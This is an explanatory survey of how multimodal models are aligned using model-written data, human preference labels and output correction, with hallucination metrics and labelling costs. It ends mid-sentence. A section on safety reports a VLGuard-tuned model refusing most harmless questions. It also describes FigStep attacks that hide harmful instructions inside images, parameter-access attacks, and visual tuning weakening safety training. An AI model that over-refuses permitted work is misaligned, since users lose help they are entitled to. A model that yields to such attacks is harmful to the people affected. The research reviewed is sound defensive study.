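# The limits of aligning multimodal models with outside data, human labels and output correction

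## How multimodal models are aligned and what the process takes from outside

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a kitchen and ask what is on the table. Developers build such models by joining a language model to a component that processes images. They then train the combined model further so that its answers follow instructions, agree with the picture and suit the people who read them. Researchers call this further training alignment. They also use the word more narrowly, for matching image features to the language model's internal format, and papers often switch between the two meanings.

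Almost every step of alignment needs resources from outside the model, such as photographs, answers from a stronger model, or human judgments about which of two answers is better. Since about 2024, some researchers have argued that dependence on these resources holds vision-language models back, and have tried to replace them with signals from the model itself. How far the argument holds depends on the resource and the stage at which it is used.

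### The parts of a vision-language model

A typical multimodal model has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns them into vectors (lists of numbers). A connector converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, set the pattern with a model called LLaVA. They took the encoder from CLIP, a model that had learned to match images with captions, and the language model Vicuna, and put a single trainable matrix between them:

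$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ contains the encoder's features, $W$ is the connector, and $H_v$ is a sequence of vectors, each the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes image patches as if they were words. Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model from Alibaba, works the same way. Its patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

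*An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that joining ready-made parts often takes less computation than training image and text encoders from scratch. But a LLaVA-style model built this way depends on a large outside dataset before alignment begins, because it uses CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web.

The same basic design is still in use, at a larger scale. LLaVA's developers trained the connector on 595,000 image-caption pairs while keeping the encoder and language model fixed. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same step with 67 billion tokens, then training all three parts together on roughly 2.1 trillion tokens. Qwen3-VL's connector is a small two-layer network instead of a single matrix, and extra connectors feed features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers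 of the language model. Its largest version has 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

Much of the research on alignment uses the far smaller LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 successor to LLaVA with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose it for *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* because it was the most widely used open model and earlier preference-tuning studies had used it. Using the same model makes results easy to compare with one another but harder to apply to a model like Qwen3-VL.

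### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is supervised training on examples, each with an image, a prompt and a desired answer. For an image $I$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens, the model assigns the answer a probability

$$p_\theta(y \mid I, x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(y_i \mid I, x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token, $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the parameters that training may change. Training adjusts $\theta$ to raise this probability for the desired answers. Liu and colleagues used 158,000 such examples, with text from GPT-4 in a version that could not see images, and updated the connector and the language model while the encoder stayed fixed.

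The LLaVA recipe is still in use. *Byte Language Models* (2026) follows the two stages of what it calls the standard LLaVA recipe to turn experimental language models into vision-language models. *LoopVL* (2026) describes instruction tuning on 16.81 billion tokens from four existing datasets, of which LLaVA-1.5's mixture makes up 3.3%. Qwen3-VL's developers used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only.

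Instruction tuning shows the model only examples of good answers. If the model tends to describe plausible objects that aren't in the image, no example marks those additions as mistakes.

### Preference tuning

Preference tuning supplies the missing contrast by training on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same image and prompt, with the better one marked. The labeler is the person or model that chooses the better answer.

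In the older form of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on these pairs. A reward model is a network that gives a score $r(I,x,y)$ to any answer, including answers that nobody has labelled. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, ties scores to verdicts: the probability that the labeler prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l))$, where the logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers then tune the vision-language model to earn high scores without drifting far from where it began:

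$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(I,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward over the answers that the model $\pi_\theta$ produces. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of that copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which presents the objective for text-only models, explains that the penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from, and because without the penalty the tuned model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

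Their own contribution, direct preference optimization or DPO, removes the separate reward model. The objective has a known best solution, in which each answer's probability equals its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, divided by a normalizing term that depends only on the image and prompt. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. The normalizing term is awkward to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that developers can minimize directly on the pairs:

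$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)}$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over those pairs. The fraction in $s(y)$ compares the tuned model's probability for an answer with the reference model's. Before training, the two models are identical, so $s$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the loss still includes a penalty for drift, through the reference model in the fraction.

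DPO therefore avoids training a reward model and running reinforcement learning, but it still needs labels, because a person or an automated system has to decide which answer is $y_w$.

*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that leading multimodal models rarely went through rigorous preference training and usually stopped at instruction tuning, though it listed Qwen2.5-VL as a model with a DPO phase. More recent models go beyond instruction tuning, often with methods other than DPO. Qwen3-VL's post-training starts with instruction tuning, followed by imitation of stronger teacher models and then reinforcement learning, where the reward comes partly from fixed rules and partly from judge models that compare the answer with a reference. *Youtu-VL* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in stages for perception, reasoning and general tasks.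 Findings about DPO on LLaVA-1.5 therefore describe one branch of current practice, and perhaps no longer the main one for large models.

### Hallucination and how researchers count it

Most of this work tries to remove hallucination, which is content in an answer that the image does not support. One suspected cause is the text prior, or what the model expects from the words alone. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a captioning model that added a fork when captioning an image of a plate of broccoli. A language model with no access to the image also ranked "fork" as the most likely next word.

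The same paper introduced CHAIR, which counts false objects in captions in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{false objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

In an invented example, an image shows a cat on a bench, and the caption reads "A cat sits on a bench next to a dining table." The caption mentions three objects, and one of them, the dining table, is not in the image, so CHAIR_I is 1/3. If this is the only faulty caption in a set of ten, CHAIR_S for the set is 1/10. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

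The two scores can differ widely for the same model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 11.7% on CHAIR_I and 50.8% on CHAIR_S, so fewer than one in eight object mentions were false, but about half the answers contained at least one. Length affects CHAIR_S because a longer description has more chances to include a false mention. The captioning models of 2018 wrote short sentences, and their CHAIR_S on the standard test set ranged from 7.4% to 17.7%.

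CHAIR detects only a narrow range of caption errors. Rohrbach and colleagues limited it to 80 object types from COCO, a public collection of annotated photographs. They took the true objects from both the human captions and the object outlines, because using either source alone made the error rates too high. CHAIR does not detect an error such as calling a white bench black. A model can also lower its CHAIR score by describing less, which is why *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports the score together with recall, the share of the true objects that the caption mentions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR's two formulas.

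Three other benchmarks recur in the literature. Object HalBench applies CHAIR's counting method to detailed descriptions and reports rates per answer and per object mention. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers false attributes and relations as well as objects, and needs no language model as judge. Its 1,004 samples also yield a coverage score, according to *Attention Reallocation* (2025). POPE asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the image contains a chair. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced it because CHAIR was sensitive to the wording of the instruction and biased towards short captions. Half of POPE's questions concern absent objects, and in the hardest setting, according to *Nullu* (2024), these are objects that usually appear alongside the ones in the picture.

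The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* tests alignment with HallusionBench, MM-MT-Bench and MIA-Bench rather than any of these four. On HallusionBench, a test of reasoning about images, the largest Qwen3-VL scored 66.7 and GPT-5 scored 65.7. Large models still hallucinated in 2025, but these scores cannot be compared with a CHAIR result for LLaVA-1.5.

### Where outside resources enter

Alignment can also draw on outside resources after training. Output correction changes, filters or steers a model's answers at the time of use without changing its parameters, and it often relies on a second model. *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) cites Volcano, which needs additional training for the judge that corrects unfaithful answers. Evaluation uses outside resources too, since CHAIR requires COCO's annotations.

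| Point of entry | What comes from outside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Images and prompts | Photographs, documents, questions | COCO photographs for LLaVA (Liu and colleagues) |
| Written answers | Text for the model to imitate | 158,000 examples with text from GPT-4 (Liu and colleagues) |
| Preference labels | Verdicts on which answer is better | GPT-4V's evaluations of answers from 12 models, for a method called Silkie (Yu and colleagues) |
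| Reward models | Scores for unlabelled answers | A reward model trained on 10,000 human-labelled samples, for Fact-RLHF (Yu and colleagues) |
| Output correction | A second model or tool at the time of use | Volcano's judge (Yang and colleagues) |
| Evaluation | Annotations or a judge model | COCO's object labels for CHAIR (Rohrbach and colleagues) |

A method can drop one kind of outside input and still rely on others, so a claim that it needs none should be checked against each kind. SIMA, by Wang and colleagues, has the model judge its own answers, but it takes its prompts from LLaVA's training data and shows the model the reference answer from that data during judging. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 wrote those reference answers.

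Qwen3-VL's developer instead used models from the previous generation, Qwen2.5-VL, to rewrite captions for the training data, filter the prompts, score candidate answers and serve as judges during reinforcement learning. These are still outside resources in the sense that the model in training did not supply them, but the developer already owned them, which changes the cost.

### Cost, scalability and instability

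Researchers object to outside resources for different reasons. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in the published abstract of the SIMA paper, *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*, that dependence on external models or data leads to "uncontrollable and unstable alignment results". Yang and colleagues object that outside datasets, human annotations and complex post-processing "limit scalability and increase costs". The claims about instability, scalability and cost are separate, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

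Cost is the easiest to check because it consists of money, labour and computing time. Yang and colleagues say it arises in both training and use. A developer pays for a dataset once, while a correction tool adds work to every answer. The tuning run itself can take little computing time. Wang and colleagues needed 15 hours on a single A100 graphics processor to tune LLaVA-1.5-7B with preference pairs from about 17,000 prompts. If outside resources make alignment expensive, most of the expense comes from obtaining the answers and labels.

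The scalability question is whether the supply can grow as models need more. The 2024 version of the SIMA paper argues that it cannot easily do so, because collections of image instructions were much smaller than text-only ones, which often contained several million examples. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* weakens that argument for data written by other models. It describes 30 million text-recognition samples assembled without any human annotation and more than 12 million synthesized reasoning examples with images. Those were pre-training data, and their volume is little evidence of their quality, but quantity alone no longer looks like a firm limit. Yang and colleagues also worry that if a system ever surpassed both people and all other models, supervision from either might be of limited use. They present this as hypothetical, and experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 cannot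 settle it.

Instability is the hardest of the three to define. Rafailov and colleagues also call RLHF "often unstable", but they mean the training procedure, with its separate reward model and reinforcement learning, and their remedy doesn't change where the labels come from. The SIMA abstract attributes instability to the source of the labels. That wording is new in the published version. The abstract of the 2024 preprint says that dependence on outside models sets "an upper bound on performance", which concerns how good the results can get rather than how much they vary.

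The preprint offers a mechanism that could make results hard to predict. An outside model that invents mistakes for the rejected answers may invent ones that the model in training would never make, and learning to avoid those may not help. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, all four rival methods in the comparison, each using answers or labels from outside, lowered the hallucination measure CHAIR_S from 50.8% to between 45.3% and 48.4%. But the RLHF method also lowered the score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, from 64.3 to 60.4, and HA-DPO, which has GPT rewrite answers, lowered the score on the hallucination test MM-Hal from 2.04 to 1.97. The gains were therefore uneven across benchmarks, at least in these tests, which were run by the developers of a competing method. With only one score per method and benchmark, the tests can't show whether a second run of the same procedure would give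 a different result.

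## Instruction data written by other models

Instruction tuning needs a large supply of example answers, and people write them slowly. Since 2023, developers have had other AI models write many of them. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student.

### The LLaVA recipe

LLaVA's teacher was the text-only version of GPT-4. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), no strong teacher that accepted images was publicly available at the time. Liu and colleagues therefore had to turn each picture into words for GPT-4.

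"Visual Instruction Tuning" used GPT-4 to write training data about photographs from COCO. GPT-4 worked from captions and bounding boxes that people had already attached to each photograph. A bounding box gives an object's name and the coordinates of a rectangle around it. For a photograph of people loading luggage into a black car in an underground garage, GPT-4 received five captions and a list of boxes with names such as "person", "backpack" and "suitcase". It was also given a few hand-written examples of the output. GPT-4 wrote 58,000 conversations, with questions on topics such as the number and position of objects and answers phrased as if the assistant could see the picture. It also wrote 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 answers to reasoning questions, such as what challenges the people in the garage face. The model being trained gets the photograph and the question, but not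 the captions or boxes, and learns to produce GPT-4's text.

The hand-written examples were the only new human annotation, but the recipe also relied on captions and boxes that people had made earlier, without which the teacher model could not have generated the data.

### Larger datasets and newer teachers

*SVIT* (2023) describes the same approach with 4.2 million examples and richer input for GPT-4, including descriptions of individual image regions. *To See is to Believe* (2023) uses GPT-4V instead. Its developers found wrong question-answer pairs in LLaVA's data, gave GPT-4V the images and had it write new pairs, and trained a model with LLaVA-1.5's design on the new data.

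*OmniAlign-V* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write most of its 205,000 examples. Two smaller models first selected photographs with enough content to ask about. GPT-4o then wrote open-ended questions and long answers, and other models expanded or reworked some of them. The developers say that cost kept the dataset smaller than large-scale training may need. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) also gives the price of GPT-4V as the reason for stopping at 2,000 images.

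The largest open collection is *FineVision*, for which Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) merged public datasets into 24 million samples in one format. They removed duplicates and test images from 66 benchmarks, had AI judges rate every question-and-answer turn, and had people inspect part of the result. Because the samples come from existing datasets, their number is a poor guide to the cost of writing new ones. Merging datasets also keeps older model-written text in use. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) describes training on 1.4 million samples from a pool that includes ShareGPT4V and ALLaVA, two sets with text from GPT models.

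Human-annotated sets are much smaller. Vision-Flan has 186,000 samples across 187 tasks, with instructions written by experts, according to *Does the Question Really Matter?* (2026). But size may not be the main problem, since Qwen3-VL's developers used only about 1.2 million examples for instruction tuning, a twentieth of what FineVision offers.

### How errors enter

When asked for a detailed description of an image it cannot see, a teacher model fills the gaps in the captions and bounding boxes with plausible guesses. COCO's boxes cover only 80 object types, and a caption includes only what its writer thought worth mentioning. In one LLaVA example, the description includes traffic lights that aren't in the picture and people gathered to fly kites, when they are actually sitting and watching. Instruction tuning uses such descriptions as correct answers, so the student model becomes more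 likely to write similar sentences.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *HalluciDoctor*, measured how common these errors are. They extended CHAIR to count sentences with a false object, a false relation between objects, or a false attribute such as a wrong colour. LLaVA's photographs lacked complete labels for these, so the researchers used GroundingDINO, an object detector, to label the objects and BLIP, which scores how well text matches an image, to check the relations and attributes. In LLaVA's 158,000 examples, 28.1% of sentences contained a false object, 36.0% a false relation and 33.7% a false attribute.

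The paper's headline figure of 32.6% is the average of those three rates. The share of sentences with at least one error would be at least 36%. But the automatic labelers also make mistakes. MiniGPT-4's instruction set, about 3,500 examples that its developers had checked with ChatGPT and by hand, scored almost as badly, with false objects in 22.6% of sentences and false relations in 35.6%, so either the checking missed many errors or the measurement overcounts them.

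Training on human answers can undo some of the damage. In *RLHF-V*, a study mainly about human corrections, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) further tuned Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter model, on VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs with short human answers. Human annotators then checked the model's answers to 146 test prompts. The number with any hallucination fell from 109 (74.7%) to 95 (65.1%). Much of the improvement on this small test came from better counting, as answers with wrong numbers fell from 38 to 25. Answers with false objects, the error that most of the field measures, went from 49 to 50.

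Errors can also enter when the text correctly describes the original image. Developers often crop training images at random to add variety. If the crop cuts out a dog that the text still mentions, the student learns to describe a dog that isn't in the image. Cropping can also make counts and positions wrong, since an object on the left of the full photograph may end up in the middle.

Yu, Yao and colleagues tested this by adding cropping back into their full method. The share of answers with any hallucination rose from 55.5% to 59.6%, and accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 80.0% to 77.1%. However, the number of answers with false objects fell from 32 to 27, while the number with wrong positions rose from 11 to 20, so the test supports the worry about positions better than the worry about missing objects.

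### Filtering, and what the filter needs

Some filters need no outside model. *Data Processing Techniques for Modern Multimodal Models* (Li, Ding and Chen, 2024) reports that LLaVA's developers balanced their image captions by counting noun phrases. They left out rare phrases and kept at most 100 captions for each very common phrase. Counting phrases doesn't check whether a caption is true, so developers also use CLIP to score the match between text and image, train a model to reject bad captions, or ask ChatGPT to find errors in the text. Li and colleagues found that filtering by models was becoming more common, but that people still made the final judgment on quality.

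HalluciDoctor's filter breaks each text into small claims and checks them one at a time:

1. A parser extracts objects, attributes and relations from the text.
2. ChatGPT writes a question for each claim.
3. Three vision-language models (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4) answer the question from the image.
4. A scoring model compares their answers with the original claim.
5. ChatGPT deletes the claims that fail and smooths the sentence.

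The score $S$ for a claim $c$ is the average agreement across the $m$ models that answered:

$$S(c) = \frac{B(c, r_1) + B(c, r_2) + \dots + B(c, r_m)}{m}$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_m$ are the models' answers, and $B$ is the scoring model's estimate of whether an answer matches the claim. The filter deletes a claim if its average score is below 0.5. Suppose a text says a car is red, and the three models answer "red", "blue" and "blue". If the agreement scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.37, so the filter deletes the claim.

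The filter cut the share of sentences with a false object from 28.1% to 8.3% and shortened the text by about 9%. In a manual check of 200 instructions, accuracy scores rose from 371 to 451, while quality scores barely changed. The student models also improved. When MiniGPT-4 was trained on the filtered data instead of the original, the share of its sentences with a false object fell from 35.0% to 19.6%. Its score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning, rose from 1,149 to 1,207.

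A filter that was too strict did more harm than no filter. With the threshold at 0.9, hallucination was about the same as at 0.5, but the MME score dropped to 739, probably because the filter was deleting almost everything, whether or not it was true.

The filter uses several models to remove another model's mistakes. If all three answering models make the same mistake, the false claim gets through. MiniGPT-4 was both a checker and one of the students, so the process was partly circular. Later developers rely on such judgments when they use the scores that come with a dataset. *What Generation Knows* (2026), for instance, describes taking about 1.34 million samples from FineVision by keeping those with a relevance score of at least 3.

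### Does the teacher set an upper bound?

There is a good mathematical reason for the SIMA preprint's claim that outside models put an upper bound on performance. If the student trains only on a teacher's answers to a prompt, its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T}\big[-\log p_\theta(y)\big] = H(p_T) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p_T \,\|\, p_\theta\big]$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution over answers and $p_\theta$ is the student's. The entropy $H(p_T)$ measures how varied the teacher's answers are, and the student can't change it. The second term reaches zero when the student copies the teacher exactly, mistakes included. Training gives it no reason to do better.

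But a student that copies its teacher's distribution can still score higher than the teacher. If the teacher answers a question correctly seven times in ten and makes a different mistake each of the other three times, a student that always gives the most likely answer will be right every time. This works only if the mistakes are scattered, but many of those in LLaVA's data follow a pattern. Yu, Li and colleagues found that the objects wrongly described as present are often ones that usually accompany something in the image, such as a car on an empty road. A student trained on many such examples will learn the pattern, so the bound is most plausible for this kind of error.

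The bound also assumes that all the student's information comes from one teacher, which is rarely true. LLaVA's student, for example, receives the image, which its teacher never received. Filtering can make the training text better than what the teacher wrote. Combining teachers can also make up for their individual weaknesses. GPT-4o explained charts well but often misread the text in them, while open models read the text more accurately but explained less. Zhao and colleagues therefore merged the models' answers and had human experts review the results. *To See is to Believe* reports that adding LLaVA's older data to the GPT-4V data further improved overall results, which is hard to explain if the better teacher alone sets the limit.

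Direct comparisons between student and teacher are scarce. The best OmniAlign-V student, with 32 billion parameters, won 74.2% of comparisons against answers from Claude 3 Sonnet, while its teacher, GPT-4o, won 81.3%. That is consistent with the teacher's ability being an upper bound, although GPT-4o was also the judge. However, after instruction tuning alone, the same student had won only 62.3%. It improved after a round of DPO that used OmniAlign-V's answers as the preferred ones, so something other than the teacher's ability had been limiting it.

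With human-labelled data, a student model can outperform a stronger model on a narrow task. Yu, Yao and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 scored 80.0% on VQAv2, against 77.2% for GPT-4V, which had no task-specific training. GPT-4V wasn't LLaVA-1.5's teacher in the original recipe, so this doesn't directly test whether a teacher's ability limits its student's. It does suggest that the limit applies to individual skills, mainly those the student learns only from the teacher. Qwen3-VL's developers evidently didn't expect a general limit, since they prepared some of its training data with the older Qwen2.5-VL.

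### Side effects on preference and safety

Visual instruction tuning can also damage the language model's existing abilities. Zhao and colleagues compared language models with vision-language models built on them, using open-ended questions without images. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a model's answer beats GPT-4's, InternLM2.5-7B scored 27.6%. After the team gave it a LLaVA-style design and tuned it on a standard visual dataset, it scored 4.2%. Larger models' scores also fell sharply.

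Replacing the 40,000 text-only examples in the training mix with higher-quality ones raised scores on most tests without images. But scores fell on WildVision, which tests human preference with images, and on MM-Vet, which tests general visual ability. The developers concluded that they needed to change the visual examples, because traditional question-answering datasets contain mostly simple questions with short answers.

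Adding OmniAlign-V raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 20.6% to 57.1% on MM-AlignBench, a benchmark from the same team. On WildVision, which the team did not build, the gain was smaller, from 23.4% to 29.6%. Most other visual scores held steady or improved. Text-only ability only partly recovered, with the AlpacaEval 2 score rising from 3.8% to 7.8%, compared with 26.2% for the original language model. These findings are in some tension with the VQAv2 result, because short human answers made Muffin more accurate but are also the style that Zhao and colleagues suspect of making models worse to talk to.

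The language model's safety training also becomes less effective. Zong and colleagues gave the same text-only requests to LLaVA-1.5-7B and to Vicuna, the language model it is built on. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with harmless ones that sound unsafe, LLaVA-1.5 answered far more of the unsafe questions than Vicuna did. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) cites a separate finding that vision-language models are easier to trick into harmful answers than their underlying language models.

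Harmful training data was part of the cause. An automatic classifier flagged 247 harmful examples in LLaVA-1.5's training set, including explicit material and instructions for getting around safety rules. Retraining without them helped only a little, so even apparently harmless visual data must weaken the earlier training.

The team then built VLGuard, a dataset of 2,000 images with about 3,000 questions and answers from GPT-4V. The answers refuse harmful requests and explain what is wrong with harmful images. Tuning on VLGuard plus 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples took less than an hour on two A100 graphics processors.

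| Model (7 billion parameters) | Unsafe XSTest questions answered | Safe XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, before visual training | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained without flagged examples | 22.5% | 83.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 tuned on VLGuard alone | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 tuned on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples | 6.0% | 80.8% |

With VLGuard alone, the model refused most of the harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process. Adding ordinary examples largely fixed that, and these could be text-only, but the safety examples had to include images. After tuning on text-only safety data, LLaVA-1.5 still failed on 87% of FigStep's attacks, which put harmful instructions inside a picture, compared with none after tuning on VLGuard. Attacks that use access to the model's parameters still made the repaired model more harmful, though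 less so than the original.

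## Human preference labels: cost, agreement and coverage

A person looking at a photograph can catch errors that a teacher model working from captions cannot detect, so developers often collect human preference labels. These labels are cheap for simple comparisons but expensive when the answers are long or the subject is specialised. People also often disagree about which of two long answers is better.

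### Three human-labelled datasets

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, built LLaVA-RLHF, which they call the first multimodal model trained with RLHF. They started from 10,000 LLaVA conversations held out from instruction tuning. Their model wrote new versions of the last answer in each conversation, and crowdworkers compared them in pairs. The workers chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties. The 10,000 labels cost $3,000, or 30 cents each.

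For RLHF-V, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to correct answers instead of comparing them. Muffin, the model they wanted to improve, answered about 1,400 prompts, and the annotators rewrote the false parts. The corrected answers averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrections each. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, and positions, numbers and attributes for most of the rest. CHAIR checks only objects, so it would miss more than half of what these annotators fixed.

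In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) set out to build a much broader dataset. They selected about 30,000 questions from a pool of 10 million and had strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answer them. Annotators scored every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, wrote down their reasons, and then ranked the answers. A ranking of four answers contains up to six pairs, so the 30,000 questions produced more than 120,000 pairs. Annotators wrote a correct answer when all the answers to a question were equally bad, and added deliberate errors to one when all were equally good.

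| Dataset | Prompts | Work per prompt | Source of the answers | Reported cost or labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF (Sun and colleagues) | 10,000 | Choose the better of two answers | The model in training | $3,000 |
| RLHF-V (Yu and colleagues) | About 1,400 | Rewrite the false parts of one answer | The model in training | 2.65 corrections per answer |
| MM-RLHF (Zhang and colleagues) | 29,997 | Score, explain and rank several answers | Other, stronger models | Over 50 annotators and 8 experts for two months |

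### What the work costs

Zhang and colleagues report that a question from the "long" part of their dataset, which consists mainly of detailed captions and complex descriptions, took an annotator more than eight minutes on average. There were 9,575 such questions:

$$9{,}575 \times 8 \text{ minutes} = 76{,}600 \text{ minutes} \approx 1{,}280 \text{ hours}$$

That is a minimum for about a third of the dataset, and it excludes the eight experts' time on quality checks.

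The cost of 1,280 hours of work depends on who does it. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish news report, people who train AI systems earn $31 an hour on average, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25. Those figures come from job-site data compiled by Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies AI laboratories with contractors. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes a video editor who captions clips and rates AI-generated videos for Mercor, in a job that paid up to $45 an hour. The average across all of Mercor's jobs is about $105 an hour, according to Al Bayan's *الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*.

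Specialists cost more. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paid experts in mathematics and 30 college subjects $250 an hour. In October 2026, recruiters advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

| Type of work | Hourly rate | Cost of 1,280 hours at that rate | Source for the rate |
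|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | $12–25 | $15,000–32,000 | Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | $40,000 | Dagens PS |
| Video captioning and rating | Up to $45 | Up to $58,000 | Mint |
| Average Mercor job | About $105 | $134,000 | Al Bayan |
| Subject experts for a benchmark | $250 | $320,000 | Yasunaga and colleagues |
| Civil rights attorneys | $400 | $512,000 | PYMNTS |

These are rough prices for repeating the work, not estimates of what Zhang's team spent. Advertised rates are also a poor guide to what a buyer will pay. On 4 December 2026, advertised hourly pay for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on the worst-paying platform to $300 on the best-paying, according to *The AI Training Rate Card*, a count of public listings published by the job board AITraining.jobs.

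Still, the table helps explain why LLaVA-RLHF's labels were so cheap. At $31 an hour, 30 cents buys about 35 seconds of work. That may be enough time to notice that a short answer mentions a dog that isn't in the image, but it is hardly enough to check a long description sentence by sentence.

The largest laboratories can afford far more human labelling than any of these three datasets needed, but a university group usually can't. Mercor's contractors receive more than $4 million a day in total, Al Bayan reports, citing the New York Times. At the average rate, that pays for roughly 38,000 hours of work. Labelling MM-RLHF's long questions would take about 3% of those hours. The $4 million covers every kind of training work, including text.

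A developer may also have to pay for labels more than once, because a retrained model makes new mistakes that the old labels don't cover. Some developers of text-only models have collected fresh labels repeatedly during training. Sun and colleagues considered this too costly and tried to get more out of the labels they already had.

### Why people disagree about long answers

Suppose two models describe the same kitchen. One lists every object correctly but misreads the clock, while the other reads the clock correctly but adds a bowl of fruit that isn't there. Two careful annotators could easily disagree about which description is better. Yu and colleagues observed that annotators often cannot agree in such cases, and they blame this for poor label quality in existing preference data. Even when annotators agree, the preference label doesn't include the correct time.

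They describe the difference $Y$ between a preferred answer and a rejected one as a sum of three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

$Y_p$ is the true preference, such as a preference for the more accurate answer. $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, a pattern that correlates with preferred answers but isn't why people preferred them. If the better answers in a dataset often contain the word "overall", a model can learn to write "overall" more often without becoming more accurate. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, the variation in how the same content is worded. It makes the true preference harder to learn, so training needs more labels, but it doesn't push the model in a wrong direction.

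An ordinary ranking applies to the whole answer, so the model has to learn from many examples which words led to it. Longer answers make this harder because they contain more claims, more incidental patterns and more variation in wording.

### Correcting the false parts

RLHF-V's corrections remove most of the shallow bias and noise from the comparison. The annotator keeps the model's wording and changes only the false segments. The original becomes the rejected answer $y_l$ and the corrected version becomes the preferred answer $y_w$, so the two differ almost only where the original was wrong. The annotator doesn't have to decide whether a misread clock is worse than an invented bowl, since both get corrected.

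Yu and colleagues then changed DPO to make the corrected segments count for more. Ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens equally. Their version, dense direct preference optimization, uses a weighted average:

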